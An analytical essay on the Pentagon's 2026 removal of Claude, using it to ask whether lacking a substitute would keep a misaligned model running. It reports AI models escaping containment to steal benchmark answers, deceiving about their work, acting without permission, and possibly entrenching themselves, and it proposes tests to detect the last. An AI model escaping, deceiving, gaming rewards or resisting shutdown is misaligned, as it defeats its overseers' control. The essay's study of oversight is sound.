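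Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied enormously, largely because they covered different parts of the job. Installing another model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to the defense software company Palantir called it simple. But Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude.

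Retraining people may take longer than the installation or the paperwork. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, studies *automation bias*, the tendency to trust machines too much. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The most skilled users are most at risk because they have adapted their work the most to Claude's strengths and weaknesses.

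Other organizations expected little trouble or moved quickly. Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, predicted "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single model. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week of Trump's order. But blocking a model is easier than replacing it, and on March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its employees what depended on Claude and what they could use instead.

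### A new Claude model during the phase-out

A month into the phase-out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than any other model at building complete attacks on software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, was soon using it. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the story in April, cited two sources, one of whom said other parts of the department were using the model too. The department was meanwhile arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

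The White House was also discussing giving civilian agencies access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the departments of Energy and the Treasury could use the model to find weaknesses in the electric grid and the financial system. Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary on April 17, and both sides called the meeting productive. One administration official said that every agency except the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic. Even a defense official had admitted during the earlier negotiations that the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

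The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is the best evidence in the dispute that Anthropic had something the government could not get elsewhere. The agency adopted the model even though its parent department was removing Anthropic's other models. Mythos Preview was new, so nobody at the NSA could have spent months building procedures around it, whereas staff who kept using an old model during the phase-out may just have been avoiding the trouble of switching.

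Other explanations are more modest. Anthropic briefed the government on the model and committed free resources to national security customers. An agency that attacks and defends computer networks would want to examine such a model even if it had a good alternative. Another administration official told Axios that the government has a responsibility to evaluate every frontier model, and accused Anthropic of "fear tactics".

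By June the NSA seemed to be doing more than evaluating Mythos. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

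The NSA was reportedly still testing Mythos in August, on networks in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*). The lack of a substitute explains this less well than it explains the use in April, because by August OpenAI had probably caught up with Mythos Preview, though perhaps not with Mythos 5. The NSA had also had four months to build its own procedures around Mythos, so the difficulty of switching may have become part of the reason.

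### How the phase-out ended

The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month. On August 26, BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* reported that the department had removed 90 percent of Anthropic's products. Two weeks later, Michael said the move on classified systems was "about 90%" complete and that he expected to finish it by the end of September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

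It is not clear why the last tenth took so long. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, while *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that nobody has explained it. 정's explanation is plausible because organizations usually move their easiest systems first, but the lawsuits could also have given some offices a reason to wait. It is also unclear whether the NSA stopped using Mythos in October.

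Within hours of Trump's order in February, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, and by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The department decided to use several models at once. Michael said that relying on one had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its developer might have fallen behind the frontier. His reasoning is sensible, but the change would have been easier if the Pentagon had approved a second model before it needed one.

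Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

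A victory for Anthropic would not necessarily bring Claude back, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The Pentagon used its dependence on Claude as an argument for getting rid of it, whereas people who write about indispensable AI usually expect dependence to make an organization keep a model.

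The removal of Claude may also have been less complete than it sounds. According to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI*, the government's lawyers told Lin that the designation in that case did not stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or even from using it under a general license to write software for the military's national security systems. The Pentagon could forbid this separately, but unless it did so everywhere, contractors may still be using Claude for some of the military's programming.

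### Whether the replacements are worse

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well the military's AI systems worked before and after the change. Michael said in September that people using Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he would probably have praised the replacements regardless of how well they worked. He may also have been comparing them with an older Claude, since they arrived after months of further progress.

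Another official, who pays for Claude privately, claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems, but blamed the government's systems more than its models for the difference. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so Claude would have been much slower to use there too.

### Capability, clearance and habits

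Claude may have been hard to replace because it was better than the alternatives, because the alternatives lacked security clearance, or because people had formed habits and built software around it. Reports and predictions of how long replacing it would take help to separate these causes.

| Step | Time | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a different model | minutes | press report |
| Removing Claude from the Treasury | about a week | court record |
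| Starting to move operations in Iran | more than a month | Pentagon forecast |
| Moving Maven to other models | probably four months or less | Michael's statement |
| Moving the whole Pentagon | about seven months | BBC report |
| Certifying a replacement system | 12–18 months | contractor's estimate |

The evidence that Claude was more capable is weak, except for Mythos. An administration official told Axios in February that competing models were "just behind" for specialized government work, and staff clearly preferred Claude in March. But OpenAI ranked first on Epoch AI's index of general capability from December 2025 until June 2026, so a model at least as capable overall was on sale when the phase-out began.

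Claude may have been better at the work these people did. OpenAI's relative weakness in software engineering fits the complaints about losing Claude Code. But Kahn describes the military's use of Claude on the classified networks as closer to a chatbot than to an agent. It mostly turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence. The quality of this work is mostly a matter of degree, so a slightly weaker model would rarely have made it impossible.

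The Pentagon had no second model ready because of security clearance. ChatGPT was on sale throughout and Hegseth had plenty of willing suppliers, but an intelligence analyst can't use a model that hasn't been approved for classified data. Kahn says even Microsoft Office takes months to install on the Pentagon's systems.

Saunders had predicted that approvals would take 12 to 18 months for a single system, but the complete move took only seven months. Perhaps the estimate applied only to the most difficult systems, or perhaps the Pentagon hurried its reviews. If it hurried them, clearance time is partly a choice, and an organization in a real emergency could shorten it further by accepting more risk from the new model.

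Habits and software are the explanation with the most concrete evidence. Palantir had built prompts and procedures in Maven with Claude Code and, according to one of Reuters' sources, had to rebuild parts of the system. The Treasury removed Claude in a week, while the Pentagon took seven months. Claude was equally capable at both, so a difference in capability between Claude and ChatGPT cannot explain the gap on its own. The Treasury may have used Claude for easier work, but Lockheed's forecast also suggests that an organization can avoid much of the difficulty by never building its work around one model.

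Replacing Claude took a lot of time and work, but there is little sign that the military lacked a substitute for most of what it did with the model. The Pentagon switched to products that already existed or appeared within months, and most of the delay came from approvals and rebuilding. Only the NSA's use of Mythos in the spring looks like dependence on a capability that other models lacked, and Mythos probably had no substitute for only about 11 weeks.

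However, the seven months were manageable partly because Claude kept running while the Pentagon prepared its replacements. If Hegseth had ordered an immediate shutdown on March 5, the military would have lost its main AI model for classified work before anyone had approved and installed another. Stanley's estimate implies that the operations in Iran could have gone without a replacement for more than a month. OpenAI's equally capable model would not have helped much during that time.

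## Whether a missing substitute would keep a misaligned model switched on

The Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude even though it had no approved replacement for classified work, so a missing substitute doesn't guarantee that a model stays on. Lacking a substitute does make switching the model off more disruptive, and whoever is in charge has to judge whether the danger justifies the disruption.

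### The cost in numbers

Suppose the best model does work worth $100 million a week to the decider. With a close rival, the next best model's work is worth $90 million a week, and a model as good as the best arrives after seven weeks. With a distant rival, the next best model's work is worth $40 million a week, and an equally good model takes 30 weeks to arrive. Switching costs $50 million in either case.

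| | Calculation | Cost of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Close rival | (100 − 90) × 7 + 50 | 120 |
| Distant rival | (100 − 40) × 30 + 50 | 1,850 |

The median time in the lead since GPT-4 is seven weeks, and no model since then has led for close to 30 weeks. The example with a close rival is therefore more realistic for general capability at the public frontier.

Whether 1,850 is enough to keep a model running depends on the harm the model might do. Suppose a misaligned model could cause damage of 10,000. Someone who weighs this properly would switch it off if the chance of that damage was above 1.2 percent with a close rival, or 18.5 percent with a distant one. If they put the chance at 5 percent, they would switch it off only if the rival was close. If the damage would instead be 1,000,000, the threshold is below 0.2 percent even with a distant rival, so the missing substitute hardly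 matters.

These thresholds exaggerate the effect of a long lead, because a model that stays on for 30 weeks also has 30 weeks to do damage. Converted to weekly risks, the thresholds are about 0.17 percent with a close rival and 0.68 percent with a distant one, a fourfold difference instead of a fifteenfold one. Most of the remaining difference comes from the gap between the models.

Besides keeping the model for all 30 weeks or losing it for good, a decider could switch it off for two weeks while investigators examine it. With a distant rival, the loss would be 170, or 220 if switching back adds another 50. That is roughly a tenth of 1,850, and no other way to learn more would lose less.

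### Who decides and what they lose

Customers can stop using a model, but they can't switch it off for anyone else. They lose little by leaving if they can move to a close rival. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can do this, and Parekh notes that the two companies' top list prices are also the same. Some large distributors make switching easy. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes Microsoft and Amazon as content to let others lead and to send each customer to a suitable model. Each has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they lose less than most if customers move from one to the other.

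When a developer shuts down a model, it loses the sales that move to its rival. Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion in November, or about $1.6 billion a week. The developer would keep some of that revenue through its older models, but it could still lose hundreds of millions of dollars a week even if its customers barely noticed the shutdown.

The developer also bears only part of the harm. If a misaligned model would do damage of 1,000,000 and the company expects to bear 1 percent of it, a purely selfish company would count only 10,000. With a distant rival, its threshold for switching off would be 18.5 percent, whereas the right threshold for society as a whole is below 0.2 percent. This gap is the best argument against leaving the decision to developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that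 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slowdown.

By contrast, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in summer 2026 asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI down if necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

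A government loses no sales when a model is switched off, and it can use a domestic competitor's model for most purposes. But it may fear falling behind another country. The US government could stop one American company and still have the others, but if it had to stop them all, it would give up part of a lead over China that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says is rarely more than six to 12 months.

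### Leading models that went offline or never came out

Anthropic has withdrawn a leading model from its customers once, in June 2026, when the government ordered it to because of possible misuse rather than misalignment. Anthropic said on the day it received the government's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government took Fable 5 offline because Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the government took the model offline for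 something its substitutes could do equally well.

The episode shows that a leading model can be switched off within hours, on thin evidence. But it was an easy case, because Fable 5 was three days old and had a close competitor. The 19 days offline still hurt Anthropic's position. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, while Fable 5 was unavailable (MarketScale, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back*). OpenAI was constrained too, because the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

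In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of a more capable model because of its behavior, but the model had not yet gone on sale. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking for permission.

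OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it went about six weeks without a new flagship. Meanwhile, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was at or near the top of the ECI. OpenAI's decision is encouraging, but the company gave up fairly little by making it.

Both companies had already paused some training that summer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment while trying to solve the ExploitGym benchmark. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the benchmark's solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was mainly responsible. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks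 after incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

Both pauses applied to training, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 apparently stayed in use. The companies may have judged the released versions safe behind their usual safeguards. But we would also expect this pattern if customers' dependence on a model makes it harder to switch off, since no customer was relying on the training.

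OpenAI seems to have been able to afford the pauses. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the breach. OpenAI was approaching revenue of $70 billion a year in November, and at that rate it would earn $15 million in less than two hours. The new safeguards may cost much more, because they add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. Even so, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models after another incident on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

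There seems to be no case yet of a developer choosing to withdraw the leading model from its customers because the model was misaligned.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The most deliberate slowdown so far is Anthropic's. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its parameters. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees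 from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suspects it is slightly too low. The expected effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they learn in the meantime.

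Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. If the company kept the wait as AI took over more of its research, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland's group estimates would delay full automation by about two months. Both delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

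The waiting period is more like a shutdown than the training delay is, because researchers have to work for two weeks with something worse than their best model. During the training delay, Anthropic keeps selling its current models, so its customers don't need a substitute and its revenue continues. Anthropic would lose something only later, and only if a competitor got ahead.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. Investors would probably have reacted very differently if Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.2. The delay is good evidence that a leading developer will give up some time for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would switch off a model that earns money. A delay would also do nothing about a misaligned model already in use.

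### Reasons to expect a shutdown anyway

Going back to the developer's previous model can reduce the loss considerably. Suppose the previous model is worth 75 a week and switching back loses only 10 because it is familiar. The loss with a distant rival then falls from 1,850 to 760. The older model may also be safer, though going back to it only helps if the fault is new. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did worse than its predecessor on honesty, so OpenAI had a more honest model to fall back on.

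A short lead also means that little is lost by going without the best model until an equal arrives. With a close rival, the loss is 10 a week for seven weeks. But people can also use a short lead to argue for leaving the suspect model on. A company could keep it running for seven more weeks and retire it quietly when the next one is ready. It would avoid the loss of 70 and accept seven weeks of risk. If each new model was also suspect, the company could keep making the same argument and would always be running a suspect model.

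A misaligned model may not stay the best, and its own developer is as likely as anyone to replace it, so capability gives it little protection against being switched off. Making itself hard to remove would protect it better, since even a model ranked second or third on every index could be very hard to switch off. In the close-rival example, raising the switching cost from 50 to 500 raises the total from 120 to 570, although the rival is just as good as before. The Pentagon's experience also supports this, since approvals and rebuilding took up most of the seven months.

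People are also most likely to find faults in the most capable models, because these models attract scrutiny. Anthropic says that it, governments and outside organizations spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The company has since promised the US government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

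Scrutiny makes people more likely to learn that a model is misaligned, but they are less likely to act on what they learn if they depend on the model. Scrutiny works best before release, when dependence is lowest, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. A fault that appears only after a year of use would be much harder to act on.

### Fear of losing a race

The cost formula leaves out the risk that a competitor gets ahead and stays ahead. Suppose a developer or government fears losing a race to a close rival. If it values not losing at 5,000 and thinks a shutdown would raise its chance of losing by 20 percentage points, that adds 1,000 to the cost of switching off. The total rises from 120 to 1,120 even though the rival is close.

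Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Anthropic has made a similar argument about pausing alone. In a passage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company wrote that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic said in June that a joint pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

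This is a reasonable argument against pausing development, but a much weaker one for keeping a particular misaligned model running. A company that pauses research while others continue barely delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities, whereas switching off a model that is working against people stops that model from doing so, whoever leads afterwards. The race argument then holds only if the competitor's lead is itself dangerous, for example because its model has the same fault or a hostile state controls it.

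Amodei takes the second possibility seriously. He rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. They disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, so the American lead would end long before the work was done. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

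Neither position settles what a government would do if it had one suspect model and a competitor were two months behind. People in that situation may also wrongly believe that taking the model offline for a few weeks would lose them the race, because they can see a competitor's published scores but not what it has in development.

### Work that cannot wait

A weekly average also doesn't account for tasks that lose their value within hours. If a model is helping a security team stop an attack, an equally good replacement the following week is not much use.

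One answer is to exempt urgent work from the shutdown. The government did something like this in June when it let vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again five days before Fable 5 returned. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous of the two, but its users were defending important systems.

That made sense when the worry was misuse by customers, but much less if the model itself is the worry, because vetting users doesn't help and urgent work often requires access to sensitive systems. Someone who suspected a model of breaking out of its test environment would have good reason to keep it away from network defense in particular. For urgent work, a weaker model that people have already installed and tested is more useful than a better one that would take a month to approve.

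### When the rival has the same fault

If a model is shut down because it is misaligned, its substitute also has to be free of that fault. A competitor's model that fully meets a customer's needs can still have the same fault, in which case switching to it would not remove the danger.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the best model has a fault that will do damage of 10,000, so the expected harm is 500. Switching to a close rival loses only 120 in value, so the decision looks easy. But suppose also that a fault in the best model has an 80 percent chance of being in the rival too, where it would do the same damage. Switching then prevents only a fifth of the expected harm, or 100, which is less than the value lost. The decider would need a model without the fault. If the best safe model available is worth 40, and a safe model as good as the current best is 30 weeks away, then even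 with two excellent models on sale, the loss from switching to the safe one is back to 1,850.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that models from different developers could share faults. Anthropic and OpenAI both had agents that took harmful real-world actions while pursuing a task, and Nolan reports that both companies partly blamed the environments they use for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Axios reports that in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received a reward for it. Any developer that trains agents this way could produce the same habit without copying from a competitor.

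Two companies' incidents in one summer are not much evidence, and similar behavior can have different causes. Mythos 5 continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the real internet, a problem Anthropic called "motivated reasoning". That is not obviously the same fault as OpenAI's. Before telling anyone to switch, investigators would need to estimate how often a competitor's model misbehaves in the situations where the suspect model does. They could do this by running both models through the same tests.

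If the rival model has the same fault, the remaining options are older models, human work, or running one of the suspect models under tight control. The race argument also changes, because a developer can no longer say that its competitor would take over safely, or claim that staying in front protects anyone. Both developers would have a reason to stop together, and a government that can order only one of them to stop would achieve little.

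### Aiming to be irreplaceable

A model can be hard to replace because it is good at its job or because it has acted to make itself hard to replace, and the two can look alike from the outside. For example, an agent that writes a company's software in a style only it understands may be trying to protect itself, or it may just write confusing code.

The known incidents don't show models trying to stay switched on. Redwood Research, a safety organization that examined the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI, described the agents as seeking a high score rather than carrying out a longer-term scheme. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found no evidence that its models were pursuing their own goals. The companies have an interest in this milder explanation, but it fits the fact that the agents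 stole the answers to a test.

An experiment could help to show whether a model is deliberately making itself hard to replace. Testers could ask it to document a payroll system, telling it in half of the trials that another model will take over next month and in the other half that it will keep the job. A model that is merely good at the work should write equally useful notes in both cases. If its notes are reliably worse when a replacement is coming, that is a reason to suspect that it is trying to make itself hard to replace. Testers would have to judge the notes by how well the other model does the job with them, because a clever model could write notes that only look complete.

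Researchers could also test whether the behavior continues when it is no longer rewarded. Training can reward a model for keeping users coming back, which may lead it to encourage dependence without trying to stay switched on. If it still discourages backups or interferes with a successor's training when doing so lowers its score, score-seeking is a poor explanation. Concealment would be further evidence, but GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive about ordinary tasks, so dishonesty alone doesn't show that a model is planning to survive.

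Usage records are weaker evidence. If customers chose a model only for its quality, they should gradually switch once a better one appears. If they stay, the model may have entrenched itself, or they may just be used to it. A model could behave well in the payroll experiment because it recognizes it as a test, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

How people should prepare for a shutdown depends on why the model is irreplaceable. If the only reason is that it is so capable, it can help with its own replacement by writing documentation and testing the new system. If it is trying to stay switched on, people can't trust its help and would have to do that work themselves or with weaker models. This would take longest in organizations that have already handed most of their work to the suspect model.
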